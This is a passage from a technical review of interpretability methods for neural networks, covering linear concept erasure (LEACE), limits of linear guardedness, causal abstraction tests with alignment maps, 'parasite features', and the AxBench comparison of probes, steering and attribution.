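Conversely, if the means E[h | French] and E[h | English] differ, logistic regression can do better than the best constant prediction. That constant assigns every text the probability p of being French, where p is the overall proportion of French texts. At w = 0, the gradient of the expected cross-entropy with respect to w is −p(1 − p)(E[h | French] − E[h | English]), so a small weight vector along the difference in means lowers the loss.

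This argument uses only averages, so it holds whether the network stores language along a direction, around a circle or not at all.

### The erasure formula

The class means are equal exactly when h and z have zero covariance. An edit of the form Ph + c changes the covariance from Σ_hz to PΣ_hz, so it guards z exactly when PΣ_hz = 0. For a yes-or-no concept, Σ_hz is a multiple of δ, the difference between the two class means, so P only has to send δ to zero.

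The one-direction edit from the opening section, h − (u·h)u, prevents any linear classifier from finding the concept if u points along δ, but generally fails if u points along the weights of a fitted probe. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, removes the directions of a probe's weights from the representation, fits a new probe and repeats. In an experiment on 18 parts of speech in BERT, an early language model, Belrose and colleagues found that 20 rounds of this removed 360 dimensions and still left the concept partly readable, while their own method removed 17 dimensions.

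That method, LEACE, is the edit with the smallest mean squared change among all those that satisfy the condition:

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ).

The factors act from right to left. Subtracting μ centres the activation. W, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance, whitens it, so that activations have the same variance in every direction. Q keeps only the part in the subspace where whitened activations covary with z. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from h.

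With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

r(h) = h − δ · [δ·Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δ·Σ⁻¹δ].

Up to scale, Σ⁻¹δ is the weight vector of a least-squares probe, while δ is the average difference that researchers use for steering. LEACE thus measures the concept with a probe vector and subtracts along a steering vector. With this pairing, the edit is the same in any coordinates, which is consistent with the paper's other result that LEACE minimises the change under every inner product at once.

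A small example in the paper shows the gain. Let x₁ and z each be +1 or −1, independently, and let x₂ = x₁ + z. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Setting x₂ to zero prevents linear classifiers from finding z, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE does the same by replacing x₂ with x₁, with a mean squared change of 1. The probe here is x₂ − x₁, so x₁ is a suppressor, as in the attribution example. Projecting out the probe's direction, (−1, 1), would leave the class means at (½, ½) and (−½, −½), so a new linear probe could still find z.

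Even the best edit can harm other features. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) quantifies this harm for two unit directions with cosine ρ. If ρ = 0.6 for French and formality, projecting out French shortens the formality vector from 1 to 0.8. A linear map can remove French and keep formality at full length, but only by stretching some other direction by a factor of at least 1/0.8 = 1.25. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) uses the remaining freedom in P to preserve the activations' covariance with a chosen task, while keeping the same guarantee against linear predictors.

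### The exclusive-or case

If four activations lie at (±1, ±1) and each is labeled by the sign of the product of its coordinates, then (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are positive, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are negative. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so these activations already guard the label, and LEACE would return them unchanged. The best logistic regression gives every point a probability of ½ of being positive.

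Suppose the four points (±1, ±1) are labelled positive when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. The two classes have equal means, yet the linear rule "positive if x₁ + x₂ > 1" classifies three of the four points correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. The score x₁ + x₂ − 1 is on the correct side of zero by 1 for three points and on the wrong side by 3 for (−1, −1). These margins sum to zero because the class means are equal, and the one large error raises a convex loss at least as much as the three small successes lower it. The average logistic loss of this score is about 1.00, compared with 0.69 for a constant score of zero. A quadratic classifier can still get all four points right by using the sign of x₁x₂.

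Accuracy can go much higher than 75%. Suppose that activations are single numbers, and that 99% of French texts sit at 1 and the rest at −99, while 99% of English texts sit at −1 and the rest at 99. Both means are zero, because 0.99·1 + 0.01·(−99) = 0 for French, and the sum for English is the same with the signs reversed. A threshold at zero still classifies 99% of texts correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about the area under the ROC curve, which can also stay above chance when the means are equal. In this example it is 0.98.

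Whether a linear classifier can find a concept depends on how we measure its performance. If we use convex loss, hiding the concept requires only that the classes have equal means, which LEACE ensures. Keeping accuracy at chance on balanced classes requires the much stronger condition that the two classes have the same distribution. If no threshold on any linear score beats chance, the classes have the same distribution along every direction, so by the Cramér–Wold theorem they have the same distribution overall.

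### Classifiers on top of erased activations

Researchers often erase gender from activations and then train a classifier for another attribute, such as profession, hoping that its predictions will ignore gender. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines whether this works.

If no linear classifier predicts gender more than ε better than chance on gender-balanced data, then the rates at which a two-way linear classifier outputs "nurse" for women and for men differ by at most 2ε. This bound requires defining removal by classifier accuracy, because equal class means don't guarantee it. In the exclusive-or case, the two classes have equal means, but the rule x₁ + x₂ > 1 is true for half of one class and none of the other.

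The protection can fail when a classifier has more outputs. A four-way classifier with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) gives its highest score to the quadrant in which a point lies, and in the exclusive-or layout the quadrant determines the label. A second linear classifier can then recover the label from the four-way prediction. Earlier papers had argued that the linear layer that produces a language model's word scores could not recover an erased concept. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this argument is flawed because the scores are linear in the activation, but softmax, or simply picking the highest score, is not.

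They tested this on short biographies represented by BERT, after erasing gender so that linear classifiers predicted it with accuracy within 2 points of always guessing the majority. Classifiers with four to eight outputs could still recover gender perfectly, but the researchers had trained them to leak it, and their outputs were arbitrary categories rather than professions. Ordinary two-way profession classifiers leaked little about gender.

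On the same kind of data, LEACE cut the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their true profession from 0.198 to 0.084, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose again to 0.158. One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the mean activations of women and men over all biographies, but the gap is measured within each profession, where the means may still differ.

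### Data the eraser has not seen

An eraser is computed from a sample's averages, so its guarantee holds only for populations with the same averages. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) used LEACE to erase language identity in Llama 3.1 8B. Afterwards, sentences in the languages used to fit the eraser were mixed together, but sentences in other languages still clustered somewhat by language.

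In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) estimated subspaces for eleven languages from translated competition problems and projected them out of activations for a different set of school problems. Probes trained before the edit did badly on the edited activations, scoring 24% to 36% in three of four models at one setting. Probes retrained after the edit identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. The differences between the average activations for eleven languages fit in ten dimensions, so the larger projections may well have met the LEACE condition on the competition problems. The averages on the school problems evidently differed enough from these that the same projections left the language detectable.

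The same experiment shows why a test of erasure needs a new probe, trained after the edit. A probe trained before the edit can fail even if the edit only moved the information. Shrinking the representation along a direction doesn't remove the information either, since a new probe can compensate with larger weights.

### When linear erasure removes everything

The later layers of a network aren't a linear classifier. In the exclusive-or case, two units of a kind that most networks contain are enough to recover the label:

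ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = |x₁ + x₂|,

which is 2 for positive points and 0 for negative ones. One layer after a perfect linear erasure, a linear probe would be perfectly accurate. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, report a recovery of this kind in AION-1, a model trained on telescope data. They erased a galaxy's spatial extent from the output of the first block, and it was linearly readable again one layer later. The later layer computes only from the edited activations, so the erasure must have left the information there in some other form.

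To conclude that the model can no longer use a concept, we need an assumption about how it stores the concept. Suppose that

h = s + z·v,

where v is a fixed vector and s, which holds everything else, is statistically independent of z. The class means then differ by a multiple of v, so any edit that guards z has Pv = 0, and

Ph + c = Ps + c.

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on z, so no function of the edited activation, however non-linear, can predict z better than chance. Later layers can't use z either, as long as the edit covers everything they read. Under this form of the linear representation hypothesis, an edit that hides z from every linear classifier therefore removes all information about z. Belrose and colleagues appeal to the hypothesis less formally, citing evidence for linear encoding as a reason to think that non-linear methods may be unnecessary for deep networks.

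The assumption has two parts. The concept must be encoded by a fixed vector, and the other features must be independent of the concept. The hypothesis guarantees only the first. The exclusive-or layout, which is also how disc colour arises in the Othello network, has no such vector. Independence can fail even if every feature has its own direction. For example, a collection might contain French texts that are all either very formal (+1) or very informal (−1), in equal numbers, and English texts that are all neutral (0). Average formality is zero in both languages, so LEACE leaves formality unchanged when it removes language, and the square of formality still identifies the language exactly (1 for French, 0 for English).

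Some applications need only the linear guarantee, such as a search engine that ranks documents by the dot product of their vectors. After erasure, the expected dot product of two independently drawn documents is μ·μ, where μ is the mean vector that all sources now share. Documents from the same source therefore no longer have higher dot products on average than documents from different sources. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) erased source information from the vectors of news articles in several languages. For one small model, the share of searches whose top result was correct rose from 0.318 to 0.554.

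### Behaviour after erasure

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used erasure to test whether BERT relies on grammatical properties when it predicts words. It checked whether each property was readable, whether removing it hurt prediction more than removing the same number of random dimensions, and whether restoring it repaired the damage. Removing information about coarse parts of speech with iterative nullspace projection left word-prediction accuracy at 62%, while removing information about phrase starts or ends left it at 94%.

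The choice of eraser affects the conclusion. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test layer by layer, the iterative method had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

They also erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of larger models, fitting each eraser after applying the earlier ones. The table gives the resulting loss in bits per byte, and its last column gives the loss from predicting words by their frequency alone. SAL is an orthogonal projection that satisfies the same guarantee.

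| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions does almost no harm, so the directions removed to erase the concept matter. But two erasers with the same guarantee raise the loss of LLaMA 7B by 1.04 and 2.55 bits, so we can't use the guarantee to determine how much of the damage comes from losing the concept. Even with LEACE, Pythia 12B does worse than a table of word frequencies, which uses no grammatical information from the context, so part of the loss must come from other disruption to the activations.

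Erasing a concept can also have almost no effect on task performance. In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026), LEACE reduced language classification accuracy from at least 99% to chance, but accuracy at matching images to text changed by at most 1.5 points, about as much as after random erasure. The linear language information apparently did not limit the model's performance. A non-linear version of the test was inconclusive.

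A better score doesn't necessarily mean that an edit worked as intended. Of the language edits that Punglia and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-7B, the one that most improved mathematical accuracy raised it from 62.8% to 65.8%, but only 81% of the edited model's answers were in the language of the question. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

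### Non-linear erasure

Linear erasure equalises the classes' means. Quadratic erasure also equalises their covariances, which would stop quadratic classifiers from finding the concept. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) applied both to training data and trained networks to predict the erased classes. Linear erasure consistently slowed learning. Quadratic erasure often slowed it further, but for some networks the loss dropped sharply after about 16 passes through the data and ended lower than on unedited data. The edit had removed the simple differences between classes but introduced more complicated ones, which those networks learned to use.

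*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called the general problem largely open. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti remove non-linear dependence gradually and track how much useful information is lost. Their method achieved a better trade-off than earlier ones. It lost less useful information on the representations of more capable models, which they attribute to better separation between concepts.

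Proving that a concept has been completely erased requires more than a sample of activations. The erasure function in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) provably removes the concept completely if the activations take finitely many values with a known distribution, but that distribution may be hard to estimate from little data. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) guarantees erasure if an encoder's output is independent of the concept and a decoder can rebuild the activation from that output and the concept's value. Changing the value given to the decoder also steers the model. Independence is the harder condition to verify, because when one classifier fails to find the concept, a different kind of classifier may still find it.

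Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no feasible method can hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without destroying much other information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key could then find the concept, let alone remove it selectively.

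## Why causal tests need an assumption about encoding

Erasing a concept can show that a network's output depends on it, but not what the network does with it. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network follows a particular algorithm. If it does, changing an intermediate result in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network should give both the same new output. To find the matching change, researchers need an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They usually choose a linear one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that we learn almost nothing from the test if the map is unrestricted.

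### Swapping one step of a calculation

Their main example is a task from earlier research on causal abstraction. The input consists of four short lists of numbers, x₁ to x₄, and the network has to say whether

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes left = (x₁ = x₂) and right = (x₃ = x₄), then compares the two. Another computes only left, then gets the answer from left, x₃ and x₄ in one step. A third copies x₁ and does everything else in one step. All three give the same answer for every input, so the network's ordinary outputs can't show which one it uses.

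Swapping values between inputs can help test whether a network uses this algorithm. Suppose the left pair matches in the base input but the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "false". If we replace left with its value from a source input whose left pair doesn't match, the algorithm compares "false" with "false" and outputs "true". A network that uses this algorithm should also switch to "true" when we replace the part of its activation that stores left with the same part from the source.

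Distributed alignment search is a method for finding that part. The researcher picks a layer, decides how many coordinates to assign to each variable, and then repeats these steps for many pairs of inputs:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record the activations h_b and h_s.
2. Apply the alignment map φ to both, and copy the coordinates assigned to left from φ(h_s) into φ(h_b).
3. Convert the result back into an activation with φ⁻¹, and run the remaining layers.
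4. Compare the output with the algorithm's, and adjust φ so that the two agree more often.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps in a separate test set after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

In the original method, φ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection). If left gets a single coordinate, the swap amounts to

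h_new = h_b + [v·(h_s − h_b)]v

for some unit vector v. The same vector therefore serves as a probe, which reads the difference between source and base, and as a steering vector, which writes that difference into the base. The linear representation hypothesis is the reason to expect that such a vector exists.

### Any algorithm fits

The theorem says that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect φ exists for every algorithm that solves the task and every network that meets five conditions:

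- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give that answer without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
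- The network solves the task.

These are mild conditions for a language model. Texts are finite strings of tokens, so they are countable. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second condition, provided activations are exact real numbers. The third condition can fail in theory for a model with a large vocabulary, but they cite evidence that it rarely does in practice.

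The proof exploits how much information one real number can hold. Countable inputs produce countably many activations, while a single coordinate has uncountably many possible values. So φ can give each activation its own code number in every coordinate, and any one coordinate then identifies the whole input. With one coordinate for left and one spare, the base and the source become

φ(h_b) = (code of b, code of b),  φ(h_s) = (code of s, code of s).

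The swap produces the pair (code of s, code of b). No input produces this pair, so we are free to choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. The two codes determine the value of left in the source and the value of right in the base, and hence the algorithm's answer. We choose φ⁻¹ so that it sends the pair to an unused activation for which the network outputs that answer. The third condition guarantees that at least one activation produces this output. Because the network is continuous, all sufficiently close activations produce it too, so some are always unused. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

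The alignment map here contains a table of the algorithm's answers, so the network only has to turn the chosen activation into an output. The same network would pass the test for any other algorithm with the same outputs, however strange its intermediate steps. No test result could then count against the claim "this network uses this algorithm", which makes it the weakest kind of hypothesis on the scale that Leavitt and Morcos proposed.

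The proof uses the fifth condition only for runs without a swap, where the output is the network's own. In a swap between two different inputs, φ⁻¹ can supply the right answer even if the network can't do the task, which suggests that untrained networks might pass too.

### Untrained networks pass the test

A map can exist even if no training procedure can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find this one by comparing rotations, non-linear maps made from small invertible neural networks, and maps that assign variables to individual neurons.

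They first trained a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer on the equality task, where it reached over 99% accuracy. With rotations, the accuracy of swaps fell substantially in the third layer, both for the algorithm that computes left and right and for the one that computes only left. The original research had found the same pattern. With a non-linear map, however, the accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the drop under rotations does not show that the network no longer uses these variables by the third layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

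The algorithm that copies x₁ scored only about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, since the activations do seem to determine x₁. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover this network, because lists of real numbers aren't countable.) So in practice, a non-linear map can fail where a larger one might succeed.

The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every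 size. The maps did slightly worse on the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, perhaps because the activations of such models concentrate in a few directions late in training.

The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at about training step 3,000. Its results depend heavily on the kind of map:

| Alignment map | Swap accuracy over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before training |
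| Non-linear, 4 layers | Mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
| Linear | Rises with the model's own accuracy and approaches perfect only in the fully trained model |

The larger non-linear maps failed the random-network control, as some of the saliency maps did. Only the linear map clearly distinguished a model that could do the task from one that couldn't.

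### What the restriction achieves

This is the strongest argument that the linear representation hypothesis matters for interpretability. A probe can't show whether the network uses the information that the probe finds. Causal tests were meant to settle this, but the theorem shows that they can't without an assumption about how the network encodes its variables. Assuming linear encoding makes the test strict enough that a network can fail it, so passing is evidence that the network uses the information.

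A restriction can make a test informative even if the network doesn't satisfy it. Allowing only single neurons makes the test even harder to pass, but that doesn't show that networks store one concept per neuron. If a network encodes a variable non-linearly, as the recurrent networks with onion-like codes do, a linear test may miss it. The drop in the third layer of the small network could mean that left and right were no longer encoded there, or that they were encoded in a form that no rotation can isolate.

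Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma: a linear map may miss real variables, but a more powerful one may find variables that aren't there, and there is no principled way to decide how much power to allow. The Pythia results incline them towards the linear hypothesis, though they say they can't justify this formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the language model, so it may have learned part of the task too. Researchers working on probes had the same argument about complexity and never resolved it. Control tasks helped, and Arora and colleagues applied them to causal tests in 2024.

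Restrictions other than linearity are also possible. The theorem does not address whether anyone can learn the map from limited data, or whether a learned map would work on unseen inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Their trained maps did work on new test sentences, but accuracy was low when those sentences contained only names absent from the training data. Requiring maps to work on new names would therefore have exposed the problem without assuming anything about directions. The theorem shows why some restriction is needed, and linearity is the one researchers have used most.

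### An illusion with two directions

Linear maps can mislead as well. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, build on a warning that Makelov and colleagues gave in 2024. Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for French sentences and −1 for English ones, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is 0 for every sentence, although a positive value would make the model write French. Now swap along v = (1, 1)/√2, with an English base and a French source:

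h_new = (−1, 0) + √2·(1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now positive, so the model writes French. But the network never uses the first coordinate, and the second never varies on real sentences, so a researcher who concluded from this successful swap that the network stores the language in v would be mistaken. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and attributed it to the use of a direction that later layers ignore.

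Wu and colleagues replied in the same year that using such a direction isn't in itself a fault. Suppose that French sentences lie at (1, 1) and English ones at (−1, −1), and that later layers again read only the second coordinate. Then v is the direction along which the network represents language, even though half of it has no effect on later layers. A rule against directions that later layers partly ignore would reject this correct finding. The two examples differ in whether the second coordinate indicates the language on ordinary sentences, which a researcher can check by looking at the activations.

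### Parasite features

The 2026 paper describes a broader problem, in which the network may use both directions, but for unrelated purposes. Suppose an English language model matches verbs to subjects correctly ("the key is", "the keys are"). Adding a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female, with its output connected to nothing, doesn't change the model's behavior. But a map that combines this neuron with the direction for verb number can make it seem that gender controls the verb, as if the model had learned "the man is" and "the woman are". The paper calls such a combination a parasite feature.

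Real models don't need an added neuron, because their activations already separate inputs in many ways. The paper gives conditions under which a linear map can use this separation. Let the unit vector d separate the inputs, so that d·h is above δ for sentences about women and below −δ for sentences about men. Let s be a unit vector that controls the output, so that the verb is plural if s·h is above t and singular if s·h is below −t. For simplicity, take d and s to be perpendicular.

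A general invertible linear map can read along one vector, r, and write along another, w:

h_new = h_b + [r·(h_s − h_b)]w,  with r·w = 1.

Choose r = d and w = d + λs. A swap between a man and a woman then moves the activation by more than 2δλ along s. If M is the largest size of s·h for any input, this is enough to cross to the other output whenever 2δλ ≥ M + t. A swap between two women, or between two men, should change nothing. If d·h varies by at most e within each group, such a swap moves the activation by at most eλ along s. This is harmless if eλ is less than g, the smallest gap between the size of s·h and the threshold t. A suitable λ exists if

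g/e > (M + t)/(2δ).

Suppose that δ = t = 1 and e = 0.1, and that s·h lies between −2.2 and −1.8 for every sentence, so the model always chooses a singular verb. Then M = 2.2 and g = 0.8, and the condition holds, since 8 > 1.6. With λ = 3, copying "woman" into a sentence about a man moves s·h by more than 6 and produces a plural verb. Copying "man" from one sentence about a man into another moves s·h by at most 0.3, so the verb stays singular.

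The paper's theorem needs a condition beyond the three it lists. Leaving the output unchanged matches the algorithm only if the network already gives the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs. In the gender experiment below, where the model doesn't write "the woman are", the researchers counted "no change" as the correct result of a swap within a group.

Rotations are safer, though they can still have the same problem. A rotation has to read and write along the same vector, so it can't amplify a small difference. The paper's theorem for rotations requires δ > M + t and limited variation within each group. The example above doesn't meet the first condition, because δ is 1 and M + t is 3.2.

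A restriction to rotations, though convenient, depends on the choice of coordinates, as do the cosines discussed earlier. If every activation h becomes Ah, a swap along v in the new coordinates reads along Aᵀv and writes along A⁻¹v in the old ones, and these directions usually differ. General linear maps don't have this problem, but parasites are also easiest to find with them.

### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

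The experiments used a class of maps only slightly larger than the rotations. Each map rotates the activation, applies an invertible linear map to two of its coordinates, and leaves the rest unchanged. In Pythia 1B, such maps made a verb's number depend on the subject's gender, and their effect was stronger and more consistent across layers than the effect of rotations.

Results for two other models were mixed. At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the larger class typically multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, the figures were about 12 for the larger class and 13 for rotations. The paper leaves open whether rotations had found parasites there too.

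The first task's result is harmless because nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number. The second task is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might do so by storing whether to carry a one. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to align this variable in an earlier benchmark, but the slightly larger class of maps succeeded, which looks like the discovery of a carry variable.

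Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. Every version reached at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition adds 7 when there is a one to carry, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model stores a carry variable in this form. When they removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map for 10 had found, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at 99.1%. This small drop isn't conclusive on its own, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may also represent the carry in a non-linear way that the map didn't find.

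In a third task, a map made a sentence's topic control its sentiment label. Copying the topic from a sentence about food into one about entertainment, or the reverse, typically made the intended label ("positive" or "negative") 37 times more likely relative to the other, although the adjectives stayed the same.

The weakest part of the paper is its definition of a parasite, which requires a parasite to combine two "causally independent" directions but explains that term only informally. For gender and verb number, we can judge independence from grammar. Carrying a one and adding ten are related in arithmetic, so we have to rely on the experiments to judge whether they are causally independent.

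### Checks proposed in 2026

The addition experiment suggests that researchers could check a causal result by training the same kind of map to produce effects that no reasonable algorithm would have. If these maps succeed as often as the map for the proposed algorithm, the original success is little evidence for that algorithm. This check is similar to a control task for a probe, but it uses arbitrary effects instead of arbitrary labels.

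As another check, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the plane formed by the alignment's two coordinates and recorded the outputs. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the parasites, the inputs differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. The resulting plot is easy to interpret, but the method works only when the alignment uses very few coordinates.

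A researcher could also check whether a swap produces activations unlike any the model normally reaches. This would detect the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues, where one coordinate is always zero on real sentences. It could miss a parasite, because the model may use the steering direction for other inputs, so the altered activation can resemble a normal one.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing interchange intervention accuracy with a measure called the causal abstraction error. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the intermediate variables behave as the algorithm specifies. It also doesn't test the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. The causal abstraction error measures how far apart the values in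 the algorithm and the system are after a variable in the algorithm is changed and a matching change is made in the system. Computing it also involves changing the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, to check whether they have any effect.

They tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with known explanations, and on versions with deliberately wrong explanations. Only causal measures that also tested the parts left out of an explanation reliably distinguished right explanations from wrong ones. The new measure passed every test, and its value could stabilize after as few as 30 sampled interventions.

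However, Méloux and colleagues built the correct alignment map for each system by hand, so their benchmark shows only that the measure can detect a wrong explanation when the map is right. In a language model, researchers have to search for the map, and a sufficiently flexible search can produce one that fits. Comparing intermediate variables would not rule out the map in the 2025 proof, because that map gives the right value for each of them.

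## How the methods compare on practical tasks

A direction can be useful even if nobody can prove that the network relies on it. An engineer who wants to detect harmful requests can compare methods by counting their mistakes. If the linear representation hypothesis gives the methods based on it a practical advantage, they should outperform attribution methods and plain baselines on such tasks.

### Five hundred concepts in AxBench

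Few studies compare the methods directly. Ostermann and colleagues observe that researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. Benchmarks that score both linear methods and attribution are rarer still. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about that concept, but it scores both kinds of method only on detection.

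The comparison used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on these models. A language model wrote example texts for each concept. Each method could learn from 144 texts per concept and was tested on about 72 others. The test texts included near misses, which used a related word in a different sense.

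To test steering, the researchers intervened on the model while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 gives 0. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to score the answers at that strength.

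The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, and steering scores range from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
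| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |
| Input × gradient | 0.246 | – |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector per concept to both detect the concept and steer a model toward it. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. Prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present, or telling the model being steered to include it.

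Simple linear methods did best at detection, with no significant difference among the top three. Prompting was the best steering method by a wide margin. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

The linear probe ranked near the top for detection but near the bottom for steering, which fits the earlier distinction between probe vectors and steering vectors.

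The sparse autoencoder's poor detection score seems to be due largely to labelling. When the researchers chose the entry using the training texts instead of the published label, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

### Gradients as detectors

Both gradient methods did worse than chance, so texts containing the concept tended to score lower than texts without it. The test doesn't suit attribution, so this result isn't decisive evidence that linear methods are better.

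Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's last layer to recognise the concept. They computed the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each token's activation at an earlier layer, and added up the absolute values of its components to get the token's score. If the classifier's output were a·h + b, the gradient would be a for every text, so its size would not indicate whether the concept was present. Taking absolute values also discarded the signs, as in the watermark experiment.

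AxBench uses gradient size to detect concepts, although the classifier's own output is the natural detector. The comparison shows that gradient size is a bad detector, which few users of attribution would dispute. It doesn't test how well attribution explains the classifier's output.

### What any good linear classifier would achieve

The word-count baseline, a logistic regression that doesn't use the language model's activations, scored 0.914, within 0.03 of the best method. Wu and colleagues attribute its success to statistical biases in the machine-written texts. For example, a text written to include the Golden Gate Bridge probably contains the word "bridge". A score of 0.94 from activations is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents concepts, because a classifier can achieve most of that performance using the words alone.

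There is also a purely statistical reason for the difference in means to work well. Fisher's linear discriminant is the direction that separates two class averages most widely relative to the spread within the classes. If δ is the difference between the averages and S is the covariance within the classes, that direction is

w ∝ S⁻¹δ.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the spread is the same in every direction, S is a multiple of the identity matrix and w points along δ. The difference in means is then the best direction by Fisher's criterion. This holds for any data, including medical records, and assumes nothing about neural networks. When the spread is uneven, w and δ can point in different directions. In the blood pressure example, δ points along (1, 0) and w along (1, −1).

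Steering is more informative about the hypothesis than classification is. The subspace and intervention forms of the hypothesis suggest that adding δ to an activation should make a model write about bridges, which the theory of classifiers does not imply. On this test the difference in means scored 0.239, compared with 0.105 for the direction along which activations of texts with the concept vary most. This result gives the hypothesis some support but is only a weak reason to use the method.

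ReFT-r1 scored well on both tasks with a single vector per concept. We can't tell from the benchmark scores whether that vector is the model's own direction for the concept or a parasite feature produced by training for two objectives.

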